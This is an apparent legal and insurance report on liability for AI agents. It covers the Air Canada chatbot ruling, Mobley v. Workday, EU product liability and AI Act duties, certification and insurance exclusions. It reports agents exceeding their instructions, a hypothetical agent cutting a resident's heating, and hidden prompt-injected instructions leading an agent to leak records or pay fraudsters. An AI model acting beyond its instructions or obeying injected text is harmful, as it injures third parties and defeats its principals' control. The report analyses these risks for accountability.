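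The firm could also lose the evidence before it knows there is a problem. If the builder waits five weeks before asking about the unpaid invoice, the provider will already have deleted the full logs of the agent's reasoning, which it keeps for only 30 days. The firm could require the provider to keep them for a year for any payment above £2,000, and to stop deleting anything once either side reports a loss. It should also hold its own copies, because if the provider has the only administrator account, the firm would otherwise have to ask the provider for evidence to use against the provider.

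Once the causes of a loss are clear, an English court can reduce the damages to reflect the client's own carelessness, at least where the provider's duty was only to take reasonable care. It usually can't do this if the provider broke a strict promise, such as a promise that the agent would never draft a payment above £2,000. A strict promise therefore protects the firm even when its partners approve drafts without reading them.

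With a £24,000 cap, the exact division of blame may hardly matter. If the court found the firm half responsible, it would reduce the £180,000 to £90,000, and the cap would then reduce that to £24,000. As long as the court applied the cap last, the firm would receive the same £24,000 unless its own share of the blame exceeded about 87%. Lawyers and technical experts could easily cost more than that, so the firm might be wise to settle. With a £180,000 cap, every ten percentage points of blame would change the award by £18,000, and good logs could recover their cost in a single dispute.

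## Liability to injured third parties and duties under statute

A liability cap between a client and its provider doesn't bind an injured person who never agreed to it. Suppose a letting company in Dublin installs an AI agent in 2027 to answer tenants' repair requests, and its deployment provider also connects the agent to the boilers. One night in January 2028, a tenant reports a faulty boiler in flat 12, and the agent switches off the heating in flat 21 instead. Nora, the 80-year-old mother of the tenant in flat 21, is staying there and spends two weeks in hospital with hypothermia. She has no contract with the letting company or with anyone who built, installed or certified its agent.

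| Whom Nora could sue | Her argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Client | It carelessly let an agent control the heating | Proving carelessness |
| Deployment provider | It connected the agent to the boilers without a safe minimum temperature | The provider may say the client asked for this |
| Agent vendor | The product was defective | The product may have been safe for the uses the vendor intended |
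| Model developer | The model was a defective component | Showing that the model caused the mistake, not the set-up |
| Certifier | It passed an agent that it should have failed | It may owe her no duty |

Nora can sue several of them at once. Her simplest claim is probably negligence against the letting company, because anyone who controls the heating in a block of flats can foresee that a resident might get dangerously cold. The same reasoning could apply to the provider. If she had lost only money, her case would be much weaker under the Irish and English economic loss rules.

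### Blaming the AI

The letting company might reply that the agent made the decision by itself. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

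The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling is final, but it came from a small-claims tribunal, and other courts don't have to follow it. Moffatt was also a customer who had relied on the airline's advice, so his case was easier to win than a stranger's would be.

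A company could argue instead that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues answer that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Reports of agents exceeding their instructions are now so common that a company can hardly call such behaviour a surprise. The letting company needed to foresee only that an agent with access to the boilers might turn off the wrong one, not that it would confuse flats 12 and 21.

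California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" probably covers many deployment providers. The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, since defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that someone else was partly at fault.

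### Mobley v. Workday

A supplier can also be liable because it makes decisions for its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in a federal court in California.

American anti-discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf and under its control. In July 2024, according to the law firm Seyfarth, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency but let him argue that it was the employers' agent. She reasoned that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, did more than apply the employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

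The claims of intentional discrimination failed. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period, so the group could be very large. The court had not yet decided Mobley's separate request for a class action on his other claims when Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* appeared.

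Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't give job applicants this kind of protection. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law the same way, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that a ruling in June let Mobley's disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may treat gaps in employment as a sign of illness. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

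Workday can also argue that it is an independent contractor rather than its customers' agent because they don't control how its software ranks people. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that employers keep enough control because they can reconfigure the software, audit its results, overrule it or cancel the contract. An accountant or lawyer can be a client's agent even though the client doesn't direct each professional judgment. Chang would not extend agency to suppliers of mere tools, such as a database that stores applications without scoring them.

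That distinction would also apply to deployment providers. A provider that installs a recruitment agent, applies the employer's criteria and leaves is closer to a supplier of tools, while one that chooses the criteria and keeps running the agent as it rejects applicants is in much the same position as Workday. An employer that hires such a provider is still liable for its own discrimination.

### The new EU product liability rules

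In a negligence claim, Nora has to prove that someone was careless. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, she would need to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect injured her. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

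Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Nora could therefore sue the agent vendor as the manufacturer of the agent, and the model developer as the manufacturer of a component. The directive also covers a "related service", a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A live feed of room temperatures that the agent needs to control the heating might qualify.

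A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls the product's software remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

Nora would struggle to prove a defect from outside, so the directive helps her with evidence in two ways. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if

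- a defendant fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to disclose
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use

If the case is still too technically complex for her to prove, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. For example, a vendor with good logs could show that the tenant typed the wrong flat number.

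The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It wouldn't help Harris Builders recover an unpaid invoice or Mobley challenge a rejection. People whose personal data an agent misuses, such as the recipients in Voroshilov's simulation if they had been in the EU, would have to rely on data protection law, which has its own right to compensation.

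If several companies are liable, Nora can collect the full amount from any one of them, and no contract can reduce what she receives. The companies then divide the cost among themselves, and a liability cap in a contract between them may affect how much each one pays.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which governments must pass by 9 December 2026. Some governments were years late in passing their laws for NIS2. If a country has no law in place for this directive, a victim there can't rely on it directly against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can. The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the equivalent Act dates from 1987 and may not cover software supplied online.

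### When configuration makes the provider a manufacturer

A deployment provider mainly sells a service, and a badly performed service is not in itself a defective product. But the provider can become a manufacturer by developing its own software, putting its name on someone else's product, or substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it.

Where product safety rules don't already define a substantial modification, the directive sets a two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. No court has applied this test to an AI agent, so the answers below are likely but not certain.

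| What the provider does | Is it a manufacturer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets approval rules with the vendor's standard controls | Probably not | The vendor expected customers to do this |
| Adds a connector that the vendor has approved | Probably not | The change is within the vendor's control |
| Writes a connector that lets an office agent control boilers | Probably | The agent has a new purpose and can now injure people |
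| Sells the agent as "HomeDesk" under its own brand | Yes | It presents itself as the manufacturer |

In Nora's case, a lot depends on what the vendor expected. If it sold the agent for answering email, it could say that it never assessed the danger of switching off a boiler. If it advertised the agent as able to "run your whole building", it would have trouble claiming that it did not foresee the provider's connector.

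A provider that counts as a manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part it didn't change. Suppose the provider can prove from the logs that the vendor's software turned 12 into 21 before the request reached the provider's connector. Nora would then have a good product liability claim against the vendor and probably none against the provider. She could still argue that a careful provider would have set a minimum temperature that the agent couldn't override.

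A cautious provider would do better to ask the vendor in writing whether the vendor has assessed the intended use, and to keep the answer, than to refuse to write any connectors. Refusing might leave clients with riskier connectors from strangers.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "provider" in a different sense from this report, to mean anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. In Nora's case, the vendor is the AI Act provider and the letting company is the deployer. The firm that installed the agent may be neither.

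The difference matters most for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An AI Act provider must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, design the system so people can oversee it, and assess before release whether it meets the Act's requirements. A deployer has lighter duties, which include following the instructions for use, assigning trained people to oversee the system, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months. The accounting firm's provider deletes full reasoning logs after 30 days, which could be too soon if the agent did high-risk work.

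Under Article 25, another company takes on the AI Act provider's duties if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The third case is the easiest to fall into by accident. Suppose the letting company asks for its agent to also rank applicants for maintenance jobs. The provider spends an afternoon adding a few lines of instructions and connecting the recruitment mailbox. This turns an office assistant into a high-risk recruitment system, even though the model and the harness are unchanged, and someone now owes all the duties of an AI Act provider.

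It isn't always clear who changed the agent's purpose. If the installer suggested and built the new function, the installer probably did. If the letting company's manager typed the instructions months after handover, the letting company probably did. Both could be responsible if they planned the change together, so their contract should require a written decision before the agent starts any new kind of work. The contract can't remove the duties that the Act imposes, but it can assign the work and cost of meeting them.

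The original vendor must give the new provider under the AI Act the information and technical access it needs, unless the vendor has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will probably rule this out in their terms. A small installer would then have to document a system it can't fully examine, and would be wise to refuse the job.

The 2026 amendments moved the start of most duties for high-risk AI, including those for recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

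The AI Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. A breach of one of its safety rules could help someone like Nora establish a defect under the Product Liability Directive, if the rule was meant to prevent her kind of injury. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, as incidents involving AI agents brought new calls for liability rules.

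### American proposals on developers' liability

Several American proposals would make it easier to sue the company that trained the model. The most prominent is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the draft as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could keep stronger rules.

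If Congress passed that clause, an American in Nora's position would have a clearer claim against the model developer. The two sides would probably argue over what counts as unintended. Ignoring a clear instruction and turning off the wrong boiler seems to count, but following a provider's vague instruction in a way that happened to cause harm may not, and the victim would then have to sue the provider instead.

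The other proposals differ in which companies they would cover. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems, and a company that deploys a system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it (bill text at congress.wiki). A separate Senate draft would create new liabilities for both developers and deployers but override states' AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

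The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written model bills for states. Its *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. A deployment provider that changes only instructions and permissions probably hasn't done so, so the developer would remain responsible for the model. The institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would make these developers liable without proof of carelessness. It would also void any contract that forces others to cover a developer's liability, which would protect small providers that have to accept a developer's standard terms.

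Public authorities can also sue. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after alleged cyber attacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The case may show what a court expects from a developer, but it concerns OpenAI's own testing more than how a client's agent was set up.

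### Should certification protect a firm from claims?

Some proposals would reward safe behaviour by limiting lawsuits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their model. The same year, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from some claims if they published details of how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised cyber security framework a similar defence against certain claims after a data breach.

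No such rule appears to exist for firms that deploy agents, but the idea has some appeal. Victims often can't find out what happened or afford to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak to make providers careful. Suppose a provider's agents cause £100,000 of harm to outsiders each year. Only a fifth of that harm leads to a successful claim, so the provider pays £20,000. Certification would cost £15,000 a year and halve the harm, but it would save the provider only £10,000 in claims.

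| | No certificate | Certificate, no protection | Certificate with full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | £100,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Damages the provider pays | £20,000 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Provider's total cost | £20,000 | £25,000 | £15,000 |
| Harm without compensation | £80,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 |

Getting certified saves the provider money only if certification protects it from liability. With that protection, victims as a group bear £50,000 of uncompensated harm instead of £80,000, but the few who would have won their cases are worse off because they get nothing.

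The benefit depends on how well certification works. If *r* is the share of harm that it prevents and *s* is the share for which victims would otherwise have won compensation, full protection leaves victims as a group better off only when

*r* > *s*

In the example, certification has to prevent more than 20% of the harm. A thorough inspection of permissions might do that, but a seal like the one TRUSTe sold might prevent almost none, and the law would then have taken away victims' compensation for almost no reduction in harm. Protection from claims would also attract the least careful firms, since they face the most claims.

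Full protection also removes a provider's financial reason to fix any danger that the standard leaves out. A certified provider that discovered a new way to deceive its agents could leave the agents vulnerable until the standard is next revised. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about a framework that a leading developer proposed, arguing that the developer's other obligations would have consequences only if it were liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption.

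Supporters of limits on liability can fairly reply that unlimited liability also has drawbacks. Blycha and colleagues warn that if the law made companies strictly liable for their agents without giving them a practical way to manage the risk, many might not use agents at all. Small providers could also leave the market.

Weaker protection seems better. The law could presume that a certified provider took reasonable care but let the victim disprove it, for instance by showing that the provider skipped a required test. The presumption could exclude serious injuries and known faults that the provider ignored, and apply only to the configuration named in the certificate. Nora's claim would then survive if the provider had connected the boilers after certification. Government licensing of the assessors would also help. The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have licensed outside bodies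 to assess very large developers of advanced models (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Certification can also bring a legal benefit without limiting victims' right to sue. Zhang and Xu propose that online platforms should not be allowed to block a certified agent just because it is automated, if a user has authorised it to act in their account. The agent would have to meet requirements on security, logging and the user's ability to revoke access, and platforms could still refuse agents that didn't. The proposal would give providers a commercial reason to get certified.

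### When a certifier owes victims a duty

If a law protected certified firms, victims would look for someone else to sue, and the certifier would be an obvious candidate. The best-known test of such a claim involved the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under the EU's medical device rules. PIP went bankrupt, so women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland.

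One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always with notice. Schmitt argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did.

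The court also held that certifiers' work under these rules was meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a careless certifier must pay them. Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice four months later because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to be suspicious. In 2020 the same court accepted, in another PIP case, that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients.

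French courts have been harder on TÜV Rheinland. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a ruling that had cleared it, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that it had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it too. Courts in two countries thus reached different results on much the same audits under the same EU rules, so a certifier that works across Europe can't easily predict its liability.

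These cases rest on a compulsory scheme that the EU created to protect patients. AIUC-1 is voluntary and private, and its certificates are mainly for business customers, so Nora would have a weaker argument that the certifier owed her a duty. Two English cases suggest that the kind of harm would also matter. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a ship inspection society owed no duty to the owners of cargo that sank with a ship its surveyor had allowed to sail. Three years later, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a light aircraft as fit to fly could owe a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. Nora's injury is much closer to the passenger's than to the cargo owners' loss, though an Irish court wouldn't have to follow either decision.

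She would also have to show that the certifier's mistake led to her injury. If the certificate covered only an agent that answered email, the certifier could fairly say that it never approved the connection to the boilers. Her case would be far stronger if the certificate covered the boilers and another landlord had already warned the certifier that the same agent had switched off the wrong flat's heating. Under the approach in Schmitt's case, a certifier that had received that warning could not simply wait for the next annual review.

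Making certifiers liable for every mistake could end certification. A certifier that charges £5,000 for an audit can't pay for many serious injuries, so it would either raise its price sharply or refuse to examine agents that could hurt anyone. A duty to investigate credible warnings would cost much less. The certifier would need a public address for complaints, someone to read them, and the right to inspect an agent and suspend its certificate between scheduled audits.

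## Insurance for agent deployments

Nora could win her case and still collect little if the company she sues has no money. Insurance can solve that problem. The client's and provider's existing policies may cover some losses caused by the agent, but insurers wrote each policy for a particular kind of event, which may not include an agent's mistake.

### Which existing policies might pay

A provider's professional liability policy, which technology firms often call errors and omissions (E&O) cover, pays when a client claims that poor work caused a loss. Relm Insurance's *Tech E&O for AI Products* lists model errors, incorrect advice and failed integrations as possible causes, depending on the policy's wording. This policy is the most likely to cover the £180,000 payment to the wrong Harris, because the accounting firm would blame the provider's advice to raise the bank limits.

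However, the insurer pays only what the provider legally owes. If the contract caps the provider's liability at £24,000, the firm can't recover more than that, even if the provider has £1 million of insurance. Many policies also exclude liability that exists only because the provider promised it, so they may not cover an indemnity. These policies usually cover claims made while they are in force, whenever the work took place, so a provider that cancels its policy in March has no cover for a claim in April about last year's installation.

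The client's cyber policy usually pays only if there was a security breach or a similar event (Zhu, 2026, *Insurance of Agentic AI*). It would probably pay nothing for the agent's choice of the wrong Harris, because nobody broke in. A leak of tax records caused by a hidden instruction to the agent would fit that requirement better, but it is unsettled whether such prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*).

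| Loss | Policy most likely to respond | Where cover may stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts £180,000 to the wrong Harris | Provider's professional liability | The cap in the contract, or an AI exclusion |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent leak tax records | Client's cyber | The insurer may say that nobody broke in |
| A criminal's message leads the agent to pay a fraudster | Client's crime policy | The wording may not treat an agent's output as an "instruction", a point the insurer Chubb tells buyers to check |
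| The agent switches off Nora's heating | Client's general liability, which covers injury and property damage | An AI exclusion |

Several policies may cover the same loss, and each insurer can then argue that another should pay. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes a report led by AIUC that predicts disputes in which a client blames the developer and the developer replies that the client misconfigured the agent. The report estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may lie in conventional policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. AIUC has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells insurance that covers AI explicitly, but the conventional policies are still ambiguous.

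In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

### The exclusions of January 2026

American insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. Many base their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (not the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001), a unit of the data company Verisk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that Verisk has offered since January 2026.

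| Form | What it removes, if the loss arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and advertising claims such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Advertising claims only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under separate cover for products and finished work |

According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. The exclusions apply if the loss arises out of the AI, so Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, points out that one AI-assisted estimate could put a later claim on a contractor's whole project at risk. An American landlord with CG 40 47 on its policy would probably have no general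 liability cover for an injury like Nora's.

The best count of adoption comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched state filings up to 31 July 2026. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from zero in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed Verisk's forms or their own versions by April.

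That headline overstates the data. Trades Coverage counted filings, and one insurer can make dozens by filing in every state. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it. A Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Some may hold back because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. A partner at the law firm Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication.

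A different exclusion poses a greater risk to deployment providers. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to professional liability, among other lines, and rules out claims over any "use, deployment, or development" of AI. A provider whose business is installing agents would have almost no coverage under a policy with that clause. The accounting firm should therefore ask to see the exclusions in its provider's policy, since a certificate of insurance may show only the coverage limit.

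### Policies written for AI

In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced insurance for its voice agents, based on its AIUC-1 certificate. According to the company, the policy covers the agents' actions, such as giving a customer incorrect information. The announcement doesn't name the insurer or give the limit, price or exclusions.

Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says that the policy can cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, but it does not say whether those customers can claim on the policy themselves. That matters a great deal to a customer that makes a mistake in the instructions it writes for its agent.

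An unsigned interview summary, TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), reports that the policy covers leaked data, unauthorised advice and false statements that cause financial loss, and that traditional insurers currently carry the risk. If so, AIUC has less reason to certify agents strictly than it would if it paid for their losses itself.

Armilla sells policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* covers companies that build or use AI, and the events it lists include an agent making incorrect decisions or failing to refer a problem to a person.

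| Policy | Who is insured | Events covered | Published limit | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' policy through AIUC | ElevenLabs; its customers' position is unclear | False statements, leaked data, unauthorised advice | None for this policy; AIUC advertises up to $50 million | Insurer, price, exclusions, who may claim |
| Armilla | Companies that build or use AI | Model errors, agent mistakes, leaked data, property damage, some regulatory action | $25 million per insured, $5 million per model | Price, full wording |
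| Testudo | Companies that use vendors' generative AI | AI errors, defamation and copyright claims, injury, property damage, leaked data | None in Big I's account | Price, full wording |

Armilla's insurance covers claims made by others against the policyholder. If the accounting firm bought it, the policy would not replace the £180,000 the firm lost, but a provider that bought it might be covered if the firm sued. One of Armilla's examples suggests another limit: a purchasing agent sends orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy applies after the agent's accuracy falls below an agreed score. On those terms, a single disastrous payment might not be covered, because an agent that gets one invoice in 2,400 wrong is still 99.96% accurate.

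Testudo covers injuries, which Armilla's list does not include. But Big I reports that Testudo won't insure vendors that customise models to create a specific application, and Testudo might well count some deployment providers among them. In March 2026, the insurer HSB launched an add-on for small firms that only use AI, which covers lawsuits over injury, damage and advertising. HSB sells it through other insurers, subject to regulators' approval. Rosanes found in August that no product approved by state regulators yet filled the gap left by the exclusions.

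A company that buys separate AI cover may also have to dispute a claim with one more insurer. Chaucer and Armilla offer a combined package that sets out in advance how they will divide a loss among cyber, technology and AI cover. Zhu considers it the clearest public answer to that problem.

### Pricing the accounting firm's agent

An insurer starts by estimating the expected loss, which is how often losses happen multiplied by their average cost. Zhu argues that an agent's permissions should count for more in this estimate than the client's revenue. The same model is a much larger risk when it can move money than when it only drafts letters. Without past claims, the insurer has to imagine scenarios and estimate their costs from similar claims in cyber and professional liability insurance.

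For the accounting firm's hardened agent, a hypothetical insurer might begin like this.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Average cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong supplier | 2% | £15,000 | £300 |
| Leaked records | 1% | £50,000 | £500 |
| Ledger errors that take weeks to correct | 5% | £4,000 | £200 |
| Total | | | £1,000 |

The insurer then applies a discount for controls. Suppose expiring tokens, separate logs and a monthly test of the partners' approvals would cut these losses by 40% if they worked all year. An inspector finds them in place, but the insurer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that someone will weaken them before the policy ends. The discount is therefore 30% (0.75 × 40%), or £300. A nightly check of the configuration could earn a larger discount.

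The last part is a charge for the risk that many claims arrive together. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 similar firms that all use one provider, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that an intruder at the provider causes £20,000 of damage at each of 600 of them. The claims would total £12 million. That averages £60 per firm per year (0.005 × £12 million ÷ 1,000), but the insurer needs the full £12 million available in case it happens this year. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the charge is £960,000 a year, or £960 per firm.

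| Part of the premium | One provider | Five unrelated providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected separate losses | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Discount for controls | −£300 | −£300 |
| Expected loss from a shared failure | £60 | £60 |
| Cost of holding money for the worst case | £960 | £192 |
| Running costs and profit | £280 | £280 |
| Premium | £2,000 | £1,232 |

With five providers, a single break-in would cost £2.4 million instead of £12 million, so the insurer could hold less money. That saving disappears if all five use the same model and that model fails.

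Insurers worry more about one failure that affects many customers at once than about any single loss. An executive at the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Some insurers exclude such failures. Leung and colleagues examined 26 products, older types of policy and exclusions, and found none that publicly offered cover for one model's failure across many insured companies.

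### Certificates in place of claims data

An insurer with few past claims needs another way to tell safe agents from dangerous ones, and a certificate gives it the result of an inspection that someone else paid for. AIUC ties the price and availability of its cover to audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). The start-up Klaimee instead does its own assessment within 24 hours, using public data, 30 questions about how the client manages the agent, and more than 100 test attacks.

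Insurers can learn only from claims whether such scores predict losses, and claims accumulate slowly. As with certified installers, an insurer might need to compare thousands of certified and uncertified agents to detect even a halving of the risk within a year. It could instead collect claims for longer, but by then most of the agents would run on different models.

An insurer that covers only certified agents has no uncertified ones to compare them with, which makes it harder to tell whether certification reduces claims. It could get some evidence by insuring a few uncertified agents at a higher price, or by checking whether agents that barely passed certification cause more claims than those that passed easily.

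Poor records further limit the evidence. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes incidents in which investigators struggled to reconstruct what an agent had done. Zhu also warns that if insurers file early agent claims under general headings such as "cyber", nobody will be able to identify them later.

### The Cyber Essentials figures

The most encouraging evidence for certificates comes from cyber security. The UK government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without. People usually quote this figure without giving the number of organisations and claims behind it, or saying whether the two groups were similar in size and trade.

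Careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate, and they would have fewer claims even without one. Suppose 0.5% of careful firms and 4% of careless ones claim each year, and the certificate itself changes nothing. If 90% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms are careful, then 0.85% of certified firms and 3.3% of uncertified firms will claim each year. The certified group's claim rate would be 74% lower because of who applied.

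In that example, the certificate would still have to cut claims by about 69% to bring the total difference to 92%. So the government's figure could be partly due to selection and still reflect a large benefit. The figure may also be distorted because many small firms receive basic cyber insurance free with their certificate, and some may forget they have it and never claim.

Researchers could get better evidence from the price cut of November 2026. It applies only to small and medium-sized businesses, so they could compare firms just under the size limit with firms just over it. If many more of the smaller firms get certified and their claims fall, differences in how careful the firms already were are unlikely to explain the fall.

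Even a large effect might not carry over to agents. Cyber Essentials covers controls such as software updates and passwords, which would not have stopped the agent from confusing two suppliers called Harris. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. (The match with the government's 92% is a coincidence.) Kenneally's company sells data to insurers, so she has a commercial reason to stress the difference, but an insurer should not give an agent the same discount that Cyber Essentials earns for a network.

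### Could insurers regulate deployment providers?

Insurers can refuse cover, charge more for poor work and insist on particular controls without waiting for a new law. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies are already retreating from voluntary promises. He points to the car insurers that developed crash tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AIUC-led report, adds the example of the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn what was injuring patients.

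Cyber insurance has a weaker record. Through much of the 2010s, insurers competed for customers with low prices and short questionnaires. Many began to require basic protections, such as a second login step, only after ransomware claims soared around 2020, though these requirements did then change customers' behaviour. Kenneally has warned that insurers could repeat the mistake with AI.

Insurers also relied on customers' own answers. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had said it used a second login step. Travelers alleged that it learned after a ransomware attack that the company used this step only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so Travelers did not have to pay, but asking about the login step had not prevented the attack.

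Exclusions further weaken insurers' influence, because an insurer that won't cover agents has no reason to inspect them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the current wave of exclusions with those that followed early cyber losses. Those earlier exclusions came with a booming market in separate cyber policies, but AI cover is still scarce, so many clients may go without.

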